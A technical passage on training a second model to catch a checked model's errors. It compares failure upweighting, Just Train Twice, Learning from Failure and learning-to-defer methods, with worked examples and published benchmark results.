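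The bound also holds only for the distribution the examples came from. On other kinds of input, ε₁ and ε₂ can both be higher, and the derivation does not limit them.

### What λ does by itself

A developer can choose a different λ from AdaBoost's. To isolate the effect of λ, suppose the training data is unlimited and the checker can learn any rule. The task is still yes/no, and e(x) is the probability that the checked model is wrong on inputs that look like x.

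If the checker agrees with the model on those inputs, it is wrong on a share e(x) of them, and each mistake costs λ because it falls on a failure. If it contradicts the model, it is wrong on the remaining 1 − e(x), and each mistake costs 1. Contradicting is cheaper when 1 − e(x) < λe(x), which rearranges to

e(x) > 1 / (1 + λ)

The best checker therefore contradicts the model wherever e(x) exceeds this threshold. The threshold is 0.5 with λ = 1, 0.1 with λ = 9, and 0.01 with λ = 99. With AdaBoost's λ, it is ε₁, so the best checker would contradict the model wherever the model is less reliable than its average.

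In an invented task with three kinds of input, the checked model is wrong 2% of the time on the easiest 80% of inputs, 20% of the time on the next 15%, and 60% of the time on the hardest 5%. Its overall error rate is 7.6%.

| λ | Inputs on which the checker contradicts the model | Coincident failures | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The hardest 5% | 4.6% | 2% |
| 9 | The hardest 20% | 1.6% | 14% |
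| 99 | All of them | 0% | 92.4% |

Raising λ from 1 to 9 removes about two-thirds of the coincident failures but increases false alarms sevenfold. Training an ordinary judge to estimate e(x) and raising an alarm when the estimate exceeds 0.1 instead of 0.5 gives the same result without reweighting. The exact value of λ often makes no difference. In this example, every λ between 4 and 49 gives the same checker.

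Reducing misses at a fixed false-alarm rate requires a better estimate of e(x). Suppose a better checker can distinguish two kinds of input within the middle 15%. The model is wrong half the time on the first kind, which makes up 5% of all inputs, and 5% of the time on the second, which makes up 10%. Their average error rate is still 20%. If the checker raises an alarm on the first kind as well as on the hardest inputs, false alarms are 4.5% and coincident failures are 2.1%. The original checker could match that false-alarm rate only by raising alarms on a random fifth of the middle group, which would leave coincident failures at 4.0%.

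With unlimited data, λ contributes nothing to such an improvement. With limited data it could help, because it determines which mistakes the checker learns most from. But raising λ above 1 also reduces the effective number of examples. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, use a standard formula for this number, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For 10,000 examples of which 1,000 are failures, λ = 9 leaves the equivalent of 3,600 equally weighted examples. λ = 99 leaves about 1,200, not many more than the number of failures.

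### Just Train Twice

The best-known attempt to make failure weights improve what a neural network learns is Just Train Twice, or JTT. Its aim was to improve a single classifier on neglected groups of inputs. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, give this procedure:

1. Train an identification network in the ordinary way, but for only T epochs.
2. Collect the training examples that it gets wrong. They call this the error set.
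3. Train a final network on a dataset in which each example from the error set appears λ times and every other example once.
4. Choose T, λ and the other training settings by the final network's accuracy on its worst group, using a validation set in which people have marked the groups.

The identification network is not needed after the second step. But a checked model stays in use, and its checker needs to be right on the inputs that particular model gets wrong.

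Liu and colleagues tested JTT on Waterbirds, with its misleading backgrounds, and three other datasets. In CelebA, the task is to tell whether a person in a celebrity photograph is blond, and most of the blond people are women. In MultiNLI, it is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, and words such as "never" are more common in contradictions. In CivilComments, it is to decide whether an online comment is toxic, and toxic comments mention certain religions and other identities more often. They used ResNet-50s for images and BERT models for text, both small by current standards.

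| Dataset | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, JTT | Average, ordinary training | Average, JTT | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 86.7% | 97.3% | 93.3% | 100 |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 81.1% | 95.6% | 88.0% | 50 |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 72.6% | 82.4% | 78.6% | 6 |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 69.3% | 92.6% | 91.1% | 6 |

Accuracy on the worst group rose by 16 points on average, while overall accuracy fell by 4 points. This closed about three-quarters of the gap to group DRO, which minimises the loss on the worst group and needs a group label for every training example. Scores vary between papers, so the 72.6% for ordinary training on Waterbirds differs from Pezeshki and colleagues' 61%.

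The chosen values of λ are mostly larger than AdaBoost's rule would give. By Liu and colleagues' figures, the error set on Waterbirds contained about 5.5% of the training data, for which AdaBoost would set λ at about 17. The chosen value of 100 gave the error set about 85% of the total weight. On CivilComments, λ = 6 gave the error set a little under half.

### What the error set contained

On Waterbirds, the error set included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, the group on which ordinary training did worst, but they made up only 19% of the set. Landbirds on water made up roughly 27%, and about half of the set was waterbirds on water, where the background matches the bird. Liu and colleagues think those pictures ended up there because waterbirds are the rarer label, at 23% of the data. Removing the waterbirds on water from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%.

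In the original data, 98% of the birds on land backgrounds are landbirds and 85% of those on water backgrounds are waterbirds, so a network can classify most images correctly without using the bird itself. By a rough calculation from the same figures, the weighting lowers these shares to about 44% and 67%. The background then predicts the type of bird poorly, and the network has to use the bird to do well.

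Weighting could improve a checker's estimate of e(x) by leading it to use the bird as well as the background. A picture of a bird normally shows which kind it is, so a checker that used both could predict almost exactly where a network that relies on backgrounds goes wrong. For such a checker, e(x) would be close to 0 or 1 everywhere, and the threshold set by λ would hardly matter.

On CivilComments, by contrast, toxic comments were about 8.5 times as common in the error set as in the training data, whichever identity they mentioned, and non-toxic comments were almost absent. The identification network seems to have labelled nearly everything non-toxic, so its error set was little more than a list of the toxic comments. Upweighting that set mostly made the final network more likely to call a comment toxic, which is the trade-off in the three-region example rather than a better estimate. Liu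 and colleagues note that simply balancing the two labels did about as well as group DRO on this dataset. JTT's score was also within a point of group DRO's.

CelebA may be a mixture of the two. Blond men were 10 times as common in the error set as in the training data, but blond women were also 5 times as common, and average accuracy fell more than on any other dataset. JTT gained the least on MultiNLI, where the worst group was only 2.2 times as common in the error set.

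Liu and colleagues also replaced each example in the Waterbirds error set with a random example from the same group. Worst-group accuracy fell only slightly, from 86.7% to 86%. So the final network benefited from seeing more waterbirds on land, and it didn't matter much whether the identification network had failed on those particular pictures.

The swap suggests that a checker can learn from substitutes for the checked model's own failures, if they come from the right groups in the right proportions. Cross-fitting could supply such substitutes, because it finds errors by networks that resemble the checked model. However, a kind of failure with no examples in the failure set gets no extra weight. The test covers one dataset with four known groups, so it can't show how finely a developer would have to divide the failures of a model used for many tasks.

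### Tuning and recomputing

JTT depends heavily on the group labels used for tuning. When Liu and colleagues tuned it for average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, its worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. Ordinary training tuned for worst-group accuracy did better than that on Waterbirds, at 72.6%. Tuning for average accuracy tended to select weaker regularisation (a penalty that keeps the network's parameters small) and longer training, which let a large network fit every example regardless of its weight.

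JTT needed few group labels. It still scored 86.9% on Waterbirds with 119 group-labeled validation images, but its score fell to 76.0% with half as many.

Someone building a checker may not need such marks, because the aim is to catch the checked model's errors, and any labelled validation example shows whether the model was wrong on it. They could choose T and λ to minimise the checker's miss rate at a fixed false-alarm rate. Liu and colleagues did not try this kind of tuning, and a validation set with few examples of a rare failure would give little evidence of how well the checker catches it.

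Just Train Twice also tests updating the error set during training. Every K epochs, it replaces the set with the final network's current errors, and it retunes all the settings for each K.

| Epochs between updates (K) | Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds |
|---|---|
| 10 | 77.1% |
| 20 | 72.1% |
| 30 | 86.8% |
| 50 | 88.6% |
| Never updated (standard JTT) | 86.7% |

Frequent updates lowered the score by 10 to 15 points, but rare ones did no harm. CVaR DRO, a related method that puts all the weight on the examples with the highest current loss, reached 75.9%. The examples it weighted kept changing during training, and at some points they included as few as 20% of the waterbirds on land.

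AdaBoost also changes its weights after every round, but every earlier learner keeps its vote, so a later one can do poorly on examples the others already handle well. JTT's final network makes its predictions alone. If it learns to classify waterbirds on land and those images then lose their extra weight, it can go back to relying on the background. A checker is used alongside another model, as in boosting, but that other model is the one it checks. Replacing that model's errors with the checker's own would change what the checker is trained to do.

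### From one classifier to a pair

These tests all score one network on its worst group. They don't count the errors that the first and second networks share, so they give neither a miss rate nor a false-alarm rate.

The published accuracies limit the share of errors the JTT network could miss if the ordinary network stayed in use and the JTT network checked it by disagreement. On Waterbirds, the ordinary network is wrong on 27.4% of waterbirds on land, and the JTT network is wrong on at most 13.3% of any group. Even if all of the JTT network's errors in that group occurred on inputs the ordinary network also got wrong, the JTT network would miss at most 49% of the ordinary network's errors there. The same calculation gives at most 36% for blond men in CelebA. For the worst group in MultiNLI, the limit is 85%, which is a very weak guarantee.

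As a checker, the JTT network must wrongly contradict the ordinary network on at least 7.6% of CelebA pictures, because it is wrong on 12.0% of them and the ordinary network is wrong on 4.4%. On Waterbirds, it must raise such false alarms on at least 4.0% of pictures. A second ordinary network would probably raise fewer false alarms but miss more errors. We can't tell from Liu and colleagues' figures which checker would miss fewer errors at the same false-alarm rate.

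### Learning from Failure

JTT collects the failures of a network that hasn't finished training. *Learning from Failure* (2020), by Nam, Cha and colleagues, instead trains one network to be biased, alongside a second trained with more weight on the examples that are hard for the first. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) classes this as "be different" supervision, in which the final model has to differ from a deliberately biased one.

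Let p be the probability that a network gives to the correct label. The biased network minimises (1 − p^q)/q, where q is a number between 0 and 1. Compared with the usual loss, −log p, this gives more influence to examples that the network already predicts well, so it settles into whichever easy rule it finds first. The second network uses the usual loss, with each example weighted by

W = L_B / (L_B + L_D)

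Here L_B and L_D are the usual losses of the biased network and the second network on that example. If the biased network gives the correct label a probability of 0.1 and the second network gives it 0.5, the weight is 0.77. If the biased network instead gives the correct label 0.9, the weight drops to 0.13.

The method assumes that the harmful shortcut is easier to learn than the real signal, as *Signal Is Harder To Learn Than Bias* (2023) states. This assumption may hold for backgrounds in bird pictures, but it is less likely to hold for a finished model whose developers have already removed the easy mistakes.

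A further, practical obstacle is that a checked model is already trained and its builders didn't make it biased. Its loss could still replace L_B, which would give graded weights instead of one λ for every failure. But this requires the model's probabilities, and a large model's losses on its own training data may all be close to zero.

In Liu and colleagues' tests, Learning from Failure had lower worst-group accuracy than JTT on all four datasets, with 78.0% on Waterbirds and 58.8% on CivilComments. It was also even more sensitive to tuning than JTT, and its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 44.1% when they tuned it for average accuracy. They suspect that alternating updates between two networks makes training unstable, which fits the results with frequently updated error sets.

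### How Just Train Twice compares now

Automatic Feature Reweighting, developed by Qiu and colleagues, trains a network fully on 80% of the data, then uses the other 20% to retrain only the last layer, with more weight on examples that the network predicts badly. Because the network hasn't seen those examples before, the first stage doesn't need to stop early. The method scored higher than JTT on the worst group of Waterbirds (90.4%), CelebA (82.0%) and MultiNLI (73.4%), and slightly lower on CivilComments (68.7%). It added 6% to the computation needed for ordinary training, whereas JTT tripled it.

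Errors on held-out data are well suited to training a checker, but retraining only the last layer is a poor way to build one. The checker would share every earlier layer with the checked model, so neither network could recover image details that those layers had lost.

The same work points to a limit on any weighting by failure. On CelebA, the two groups with the lowest accuracy are blond men and blond women, and there are 14 times as many blond women. When the first network classifies a blond person as not blond, the label and the prediction are the same for a man as for a woman. Qiu and colleagues trained a small network to find weights that would balance the groups, using only the first network's predictions and the correct labels, but it could not. With perfectly balanced weights, worst-group accuracy would have reached 86% instead of 82%. A common kind of failure can likewise dominate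 a failure set when a rare kind has the same label and the same wrong answer.

JTT still appears in current work, mostly as a baseline for newer methods. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a software library for testing models on data from different sources, describes it as one of its two-stage training methods. But many of the comparisons contain little new evidence. *SAGE* (2026) reports JTT scores for Waterbirds and CelebA that match those of 2021 to the decimal. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) also takes its baseline results from the original papers where it can, although its own experiments use a newer type of network.

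*SAGE* also reports results on a third image benchmark, MetaShift, where JTT reaches 64.6% on the worst group. Deep Feature Reweighting, which retrains the last layer on data with balanced groups, reaches 72.8%, and DISC reaches 73.5% without group labels.

Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) report the least favourable result in *Corner Cases*. They cut objects out of ImageNet photographs, resized them, and pasted them in the centre or a corner of either the original background or one from another image. The easy combinations, with larger objects on their own backgrounds, made up 80% of the training images. The test data had equal numbers of images from every combination.

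| | Easy | Medium | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.8% | 66.7% | 57.6% | 65.9% |
| JTT | 60.9% | 53.1% | 46.5% | 53.5% |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | 72.5% | 65.7% | 59.8% | 66.0% |

JTT did worse than ordinary training on all three levels of difficulty. If the weights had only shifted emphasis from easy images to hard ones, the hard images should have improved, as they did slightly with Deep Feature Reweighting. Fatima and colleagues suggest that the repeated images made the data harder to learn. The number of failures may be part of the reason, since ordinary training still got about a third of the test images wrong, spread over a thousand classes, whereas the failures in Waterbirds were concentrated in one small neglected group. JTT is sensitive to its settings, so different choices of T and λ might have given a better result, but a developer with a new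 checked model faces the same uncertainty.

Even when the failures do form a small group, repeating them adds no variety. With λ = 100 on Waterbirds, the final network trains on the same few waterbirds on land, against the same few backgrounds, a hundred times in each epoch. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) raises this objection to methods that upweight rare groups, and adds that the problem gets worse when a dataset has several misleading cues, since each combination then has fewer examples. It proposes generating new images in which only the misleading feature changes.

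## Learning to defer: training the second model and the hand-over rule together

Learning to defer keeps both models and adds a rule that picks which one answers each input. Training fits the new model and the rule together, so the new model does not need to do well on inputs that the existing one already handles well. By contrast, boosting combines its learners by a vote, and Just Train Twice discards its first network.

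In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) describe a system with a fixed *expert*, which may be a person or another model. The developer trains a classifier h and a hand-over rule r. For each input x, the expert answers if r(x) = 1 and the classifier answers if r(x) = 0. The training data consists of inputs, their correct labels and the expert's answers.

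### Replacement answers and alarms

A checker fits this arrangement in two ways. If the checked model is the expert, the new classifier learns to handle the inputs that the checked model does badly on, and a hand-over to the classifier raises an alarm. If the checked model is the classifier and the expert is a person, the hand-over rule is the checker, and a hand-over to the person raises an alarm. When the checked model is already finished, the developer trains only the rule, which is called post-hoc deferral.

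Either way, the aim is to minimise the share of inputs that get a wrong final answer:

L(h, r) = P(h(x) ≠ y and r(x) = 0) + P(m ≠ y and r(x) = 1)

Here y is the correct label and m is the expert's answer. The loss is smallest when h gives the most probable label and the rule hands over wherever the expert is at least as likely to be right as h.

Take the case where the checked model is the expert, and let u(x) be the probability that the new network is wrong on inputs that look like x. The best rule lets the new network take over where e(x) > u(x). Upweighting failures led to a fixed threshold on e(x), 1/(1 + λ). Here the threshold is u(x), which varies from input to input. Three invented inputs show the difference:

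| Checked model's chance of error, e(x) | New network's chance of error, u(x) | Best deferral rule | Fixed threshold of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70% | Checked model answers | Alarm |
| 30% | 10% | New network answers | Alarm |
| 5% | 1% | New network answers | No alarm |

The deferral rule selects the right model to answer in all three cases, but it is a poor alarm for the checked model's errors. On the first input, it raises no alarm even though the checked model is usually wrong, because the new network is wrong even more often. On the third, 95% of its alarms would be false.

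If an alarm instead brings in a person at a constant cost c, measured in units of one error, the best rule is to raise an alarm wherever e(x) > c, which is again a fixed threshold. Rejection learning, an older field, starts from the assumption that this cost is constant.

A person may also know things that aren't in the network's input, such as a patient's history. A checked model that receives the same input as the new network has no such advantage. Its answer depends only on x, so it can't be right more often than a model that always predicts the most probable label for x. With unlimited data and capacity, the new network could learn to do that and take over every input without losing accuracy. In this case, keeping the checked model is useful only because data and capacity are limited.

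### A loss that a network can minimise

The system loss counts wrong answers, so a small change to a network's parameters usually leaves it unchanged and gives training no direction to follow. Developers therefore minimise a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss.

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel introduced learning to defer in 2018. Mozannar and Sontag describe the surrogate loss of Madras et al. as an average of the classifier's loss and the expert's loss, weighted by the probability that the rule assigns to each. The rule did not influence the classifier's training, so the classifier could not adapt to the expert's weaknesses.

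Mozannar and Sontag instead treat handing over as one more class. For a task with K labels, the network has K + 1 outputs, whose probabilities add up to one. On an example with correct label y, the loss is

−log p_y − [m = y] log p_⊥

where p_⊥ is the probability of handing over, and the bracket is 1 if the expert was right and 0 if it was wrong. Where the expert was wrong, this is the ordinary classification loss. Where it was right, the two terms pull against each other, because p_y and p_⊥ can't both be close to one.

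The loss therefore already puts some emphasis on the expert's failures. A variant increases this emphasis by multiplying the first term by a number α wherever the expert was right. If α is between 0 and 1, each failure counts 1/α times as much as an example the expert got right when the network learns the labels, so 1/α has the same role as λ. With α = 0, the network learns labels only from the expert's failures.

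A surrogate is *consistent* if minimising it over all possible functions gives the best classifier and the best rule. Mozannar and Sontag prove this for α = 1. At the minimum, each label's output equals that label's probability divided by 1 + P(m = y | x), and p_⊥ equals P(m = y | x) divided by the same number. Suppose a picture shows a cat with probability 0.7 and a dog with probability 0.3, and the expert is right with probability 0.8. The outputs are then 0.39 for cat, 0.17 for dog and 0.44 for handing over, so the expert answers. This is the right choice because the expert is more likely to be correct than the classifier's best answer, "cat".

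The builder of a checker can also work backwards from p_⊥ to the expert's error probability:

e(x) = (1 − 2p_⊥) / (1 − p_⊥)

In the example, this gives 0.2, which the builder can compare with a fixed threshold instead of using the hand-over rule. But a trained network can output a p_⊥ above one half, and then the formula gives a negative probability. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2024) credits Cao and colleagues with a modified output layer that gives valid estimates.

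Consistency is a promise about networks that can represent any function. Mao and colleagues discuss a second property for limited ones, *realizable H-consistency*. If some network in the permitted class could make the whole system error-free, minimising the surrogate over that class must lead to an error-free system. In 2023, Mozannar and other colleagues showed that the 2020 loss lacks this property. They proposed another:

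−2 log(p_y + [m = y] p_⊥)

This loss adds the two probabilities before taking the logarithm. An example that the expert gets right then contributes nothing to the loss once the network hands it over, so a small network need not use capacity to learn its label. Mao and colleagues proved that this loss is also consistent in the original sense, and they found a wider family of losses with both properties. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) develops losses for several experts and for two-stage training, and leaves more extensive tests on real-world data to future work.

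### Experiments with simulated experts

Mozannar and Sontag tested their loss on CIFAR-10, small images in ten classes. Their simulated expert always classified images from the first k classes correctly and guessed at random among all ten classes on the others. A network without an expert reached 90.47% accuracy. They compared their loss with their own implementation of the 2018 method and with a confidence method that trains one network to classify images and another to predict whether the expert is right.

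| Classes the expert knows (k) | Expert alone | 2018 method | Confidence method | New loss, α = 1 | New loss, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 90.40% | 90.56% | 91.00% | 91.01% |
| 5 | 55% | 90.40% | 92.52% | 93.40% | 93.66% |
| 8 | 82% | 94.48% | 97.35% | 97.30% | 98.25% |
| 9 | 91% | 95.09% | 98.05% | 97.70% | 99.00% |

(The figures for the expert alone follow from its definition.)

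Doubling the weight of the expert's failures, with α = 0.5, gave the best result in every row. Mozannar and Sontag think this suits an expert that is perfect on some classes and guesses on the rest, because the network should then hand over every image from the classes where the expert is perfect. The new loss helped most when data was scarce. With 2,000 training images, k = 5 and α = 1, it reached 70.12%, compared with 62.33% for the confidence method, which has to train two networks.

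On CIFAR-100, the new loss beat the confidence method by an average of 1.6 points when the expert could recognize between 30 and 90 of the 100 classes.

For k below 8, the 2018 method almost never handed over to the expert. The classifier eventually fitted every training image, so its training loss fell to zero, while the expert's loss stayed high on every image the expert got wrong. The rule could therefore lower its training loss by always choosing the classifier, even though the classifier still made errors on new images. For k = 8 and 9, the method handed over some images halfway through training but none by the end, and the table shows its best results. Mozannar and Sontag suggest training the classifier and the rule on different data, which follows the same logic as cross-fitting.

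These scores don't include a miss rate, but the result for k = 5 and α = 1 gives a rough estimate if the expert is treated as the checked model. The expert is wrong on 45% of images. The rule left 29% of all images with the expert, which got 11% of those wrong. Those errors come to 3.2% of all images, so the miss rate is about 7% (3.2/45). However, the new network also took over many images that the expert would have got right. If every takeover raised an alarm, the false-alarm rate would be about 30%. When both models are right, the system loss is the same whichever answers, so it doesn't favor leaving the image with the checked model.

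A better alarm would sound only if the new network takes over and gives a different answer from the checked model. The images that the new network took over and got wrong made up about 3.3% of all images, so the false-alarm rate could be no higher than that. The miss rate would be at most 14%. Few developers would deploy a model that is wrong 45% of the time, so these figures mainly show how much the error rates depend on the way the hand-over rule is turned into an alarm.

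### Training together or one after the other

The confidence method uses *staged* training, in which the classifier learns first, as if it had to answer everything, and the rule learns afterwards. In *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022) worked out how much worse staged training can perform than *joint* training.

A small example adapted from their proof has three inputs in a row, A, B and C, whose correct answers are yes, no and yes. The new network can only draw one dividing line, answering yes on one side and no on the other, so it can get any two of them right but never all three.

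| | A (35% of inputs) | B (33%) | C (32%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Yes | No | Yes |
| Checked model | Yes | Yes | No |
| New network, trained alone | Yes | No | No |
| New network, trained with the rule | No | No | Yes |

Trained alone, the network fails on C because C is the rarest type of input. The checked model is also wrong on C, so 32% of inputs are coincident failures, which no hand-over rule can fix. Trained jointly with the rule, the network fails on A instead. The rule leaves A to the checked model and sends B and C to the network, and the pair makes no errors.

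The jointly trained network is less accurate by itself, at 65% instead of 68%. It also needs its hand-over rule, because raising an alarm at every disagreement would cause false alarms on A, where the checked model is right.

Charusaie and colleagues measure the classifier's capacity by its VC dimension, d, the largest number of inputs to which classifiers of that kind can give every possible combination of yes/no answers. In the example, d is 2. They prove that the worst-case advantage of joint training is at least 1/(d + 1) and at most the rule's VC dimension divided by d, so it shrinks towards zero if the classifier's capacity grows while the rule stays simple. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy advantage also shrank as they made the classifier larger.

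This removes much of the case for joint training when the checker is a large network. But the theorem assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation, so it doesn't imply that a large checker trained alone will catch the checked model's errors.

Staged training can do better than joint training when the expert has answered only a few of the labelled examples, because the classifier can still learn from all the others. In Charusaie and colleagues' experiments, it did better when most images lacked an answer from the expert. This matters less when the expert is a model, since a developer can run it on every labelled example. The developer is then short of examples that the model gets wrong.

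### Few recorded errors

The shortage of expert errors affects Charusaie and colleagues' error bound for staged training. One of the bound's terms depends on how well the rule can learn from about half as many examples as there are recorded expert errors, or 50 if the expert is wrong on 1% of 10,000 examples. This term can't exceed twice the expert's error rate, so it is always small when the expert is good. But a bound that loose on the system's total errors can hold even if the checker misses every failure of the checked model.

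In *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) encountered this problem with an already trained classifier that identifies days when the Columbia River is too warm for salmon. They set the penalty for a missed warm day at 100, for a false warning at 3 and for a human review at 1. If the reviewer is always right, the best rule is to request a review when the chance of error is above 1% for a day classified as safe, or above 33% for a day classified as warm.

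The learned estimate of e(x) combined six kinds of signal, such as the model's confidence and the disagreement within an ensemble. It was trained on 1,195 days, with errors on only about 98 of them, yet it had to distinguish risks just above 1% from risks just below it.

| Policy | Cost per day |
|---|---|
| Review when the model's confidence is low | 0.416 |
| Review according to the learned estimate | 0.567 |
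| No review, with the model's threshold adjusted for costs | 0.596 |
| Two post-hoc versions of learning to defer | 1.048 and 1.310 |

The learned estimate ranked errors slightly better than confidence did. It gave a randomly chosen error a higher risk than a randomly chosen correct prediction 88.9% of the time, compared with 86.9% for confidence. It still cost more because it sent 44% of days to review, compared with 31% for confidence.

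Both versions of learning to defer did worse than having no reviewer. They kept the classifier fixed and learned from 707 days with a simulated expert, so this result does not test joint training. Plain confidence did better than the learned estimate in this comparison, but when Yu and colleagues repeated it with 12 other classifiers, the learned estimate did better on six.

### Deferral between finished models

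Language models are usually too expensive to retrain alongside a hand-over rule, so post-hoc methods suit them best. *L2D-Clinical* (2026) hands clinical texts from BERT, a small language model, to a large one. Its scores are F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases found.

On hospital records from the MIMIC collection, BERT scored 0.887 and the large model 0.967. Handing over 16.8% of the texts to the large model gave 0.980, better than either model alone. On ADE, a dataset about adverse drug events, BERT scored 0.911 and the large model only 0.765, but deferring to the large model still improved the result. BERT tended to miss hedged statements that the large model caught.

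A weak second model can therefore be useful if a rule restricts it to the inputs where it is stronger than the first model. The rule in *L2D-Clinical* predicted errors with 73% precision, so about a quarter of its alarms would be false. Precision doesn't measure what share of errors the rule missed.

*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) instead defines, for each of two fixed models, an ideal distribution of inputs on which that model performs best. The rule hands an input to the expert when the input is sufficiently more typical of the expert's distribution than of the classifier's. Because the rule only compares the two models, an input that suits neither still goes to one of them without being flagged as dangerous.

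### An expert that changes

All of these rules assume that the expert's weaknesses stay the same. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) drops that assumption because people get tired. Its best rule hands over to the expert if the expert's current chance of being right is at least as high as the classifier's.

They simulated experts whose accuracy followed that of three real annotators over 50 images. An ordinary deferral system reached 90.4%, 91.5% and 93.9% with the three experts, while a rule that used the expert's recent results reached 93.7%, 93.7% and 94.8%. Replaying the annotators' actual answers gave similar gains, although the smallest was within the margin of error.

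Most of the improvement came from the rule learning the expert's pattern of drift during training. Withholding all feedback about the expert's results reduced the improvement by at most 0.36 points. Feedback mattered more when the expert departed from the pattern, adding up to 0.58 points when the expert's accuracy temporarily fell by 15 points. A checked model may not follow such a pattern if its developers keep training it, and its checker would then depend on feedback.

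That feedback is incomplete because it covers only the expert's performance on inputs the system hands over. Mou and colleagues point out that if the rule rarely hands over inputs, the system can't detect that the expert has recovered. They suggest handing over some inputs just to check the expert's performance. Similarly, a checker's reviewers need to sample outputs that the checker didn't flag.

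### Inputs unlike the training data

The best hand-over rule compares two probabilities, and the network learns to estimate both from its training data. On an unfamiliar kind of input, both estimates are extrapolations. The training loss never penalised a bad hand-over decision on such inputs, and the consistency proofs don't apply to them.

Mozannar and Sontag tested a mild shift by training on complete chest X-rays and then blanking out a rectangle in each test image. Every method got worse as the rectangle grew. On one of their two measures, their method's advantage over the simpler methods also shrank.

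Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, compared two learned methods with five that hand over when the model's uncertainty is high. The task was to detect glaucoma in 101,442 photographs of the back of the eye, about 3% of which showed the disease. If a method hands over the right images, accuracy on the remaining ones should rise. (They used balanced accuracy, which gives diseased and healthy eyes equal weight.)

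On ordinary test images, both learned methods worked when they handed over few images, but one deteriorated above about 15% and the other above about 40%. The two-stage method had learned a shortcut of handing over mostly images of diseased eyes, whether or not the classifier had classified them correctly.

When Wundram and Baumgartner added random noise to the images, accuracy fell at every hand-over rate on the images that the two-stage method kept. Raising alarms at random would have been better by that measure. This result is consistent with displacement, but the experiment doesn't establish that learning from old failures was the cause. Most of the uncertainty methods also got worse under noise, and only two still worked as expected. One of these, SWAG, which estimates uncertainty from how the network's weights vary during training, gave the best results overall. Blurring the images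 did much less harm.

The study covers one dataset and two learned methods, and both kinds of shift were artificial. Wundram and Baumgartner also tried photographs from a different camera, but every model classified them so badly that comparing hand-over rules was pointless.

Yu and colleagues add a separate test for unfamiliar inputs. If a day's measurements lie further from the training data than 95% of the training days do, their system sets the estimated chance of error to at least one half. If the reviewer is never wrong, this triggers a review whenever an error would cost more than twice as much as the review.

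At ten other river stations, the test flagged every day, so the system missed none of the model's errors but raised a false alarm on every correct prediction. Reviewing everything was the cheapest policy at eight of the ten stations, but only if reviewers were always right and had unlimited time. The test also can't detect a change in how the measurements relate to water temperature if the measurements still look familiar.

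## Making the weights change what a large network learns

A weight changes what a model learns only if the model has to trade one example off against another. The threshold 1/(1 + λ) came from inputs on which the checker could not avoid some mistakes, so it mattered which mistakes had more weight. An *overparameterised network* is large enough to fit every training example whatever the weights, so it faces no such trade-off. With cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, an example whose correct label gets a probability of 0.999 has a loss of about 0.001. Multiplying that by ten gives about 0.01, which still leaves training almost nothing to reduce.

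### One failure with ten times the weight

The smallest useful case has two training examples and a judge with a single input, x. At x = 1 the checked model was wrong, so the judge should raise an alarm, and at x = −1 it was right. The judge computes a score wx + b and raises an alarm when the score is positive. The margins are m₁ = w + b for the failure and m₀ = w − b for the ordinary example. The loss is

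λe^(−m₁) + e^(−m₀)

which behaves like cross-entropy once both examples fit. If w and b start at zero and gradient descent takes very small steps for a total time t, the margins have an exact solution:

m₁ = ln(1 + 2λt) and m₀ = ln(1 + 2t)

The boundary between alarm and no alarm lies at x = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + m₁). With λ = 1 it stays at 0, halfway between the examples. With λ = 10 it moves as follows:

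| Training time (t) | Boundary | Weighted loss on the failure | Loss on the ordinary example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after the start | −0.82 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | −0.47 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| 10 | −0.27 | 0.050 | 0.048 |
| 100 | −0.18 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |
| 1,000,000 | −0.07 | 0.0000005 | 0.0000005 |
| No limit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Early on, the judge would flag almost everything between the two examples. By t = 10 the two losses are nearly equal, and the tenfold weight has little further effect. The gap between the margins never exceeds ln 10, or about 2.3, while the margins grow without limit, so the boundary drifts back to the middle. This is the *maximum-margin* boundary, the one farthest from the nearest examples on either side.

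Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved the general version for linear classifiers on separable data, meaning data that some linear classifier can classify without error. The classifier drifts toward the maximum-margin direction at the very slow rate of 1/log t whatever the weights are, and the weights affect only how far along it is at a given time. On non-separable data, the weights still help determine where training ends.

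### How the effect fades in real networks

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, first documented that the effect of weighting fades as neural networks train. They trained a small convolutional network to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 pictures, using 17 class weightings that ranged from 256:1 in favour of one class to 256:1 in favour of the other. The weighting strongly affected the network early in training, but after 1,000 epochs, the share of test pictures that a network labelled "dog" had no clear relation to its class weighting.

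The networks also agreed on individual pictures. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models gave a test picture the same label, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting point. (The comparison is a little unfair, because each of the 17 was a majority vote over nine starting points, which smooths out chance differences.)

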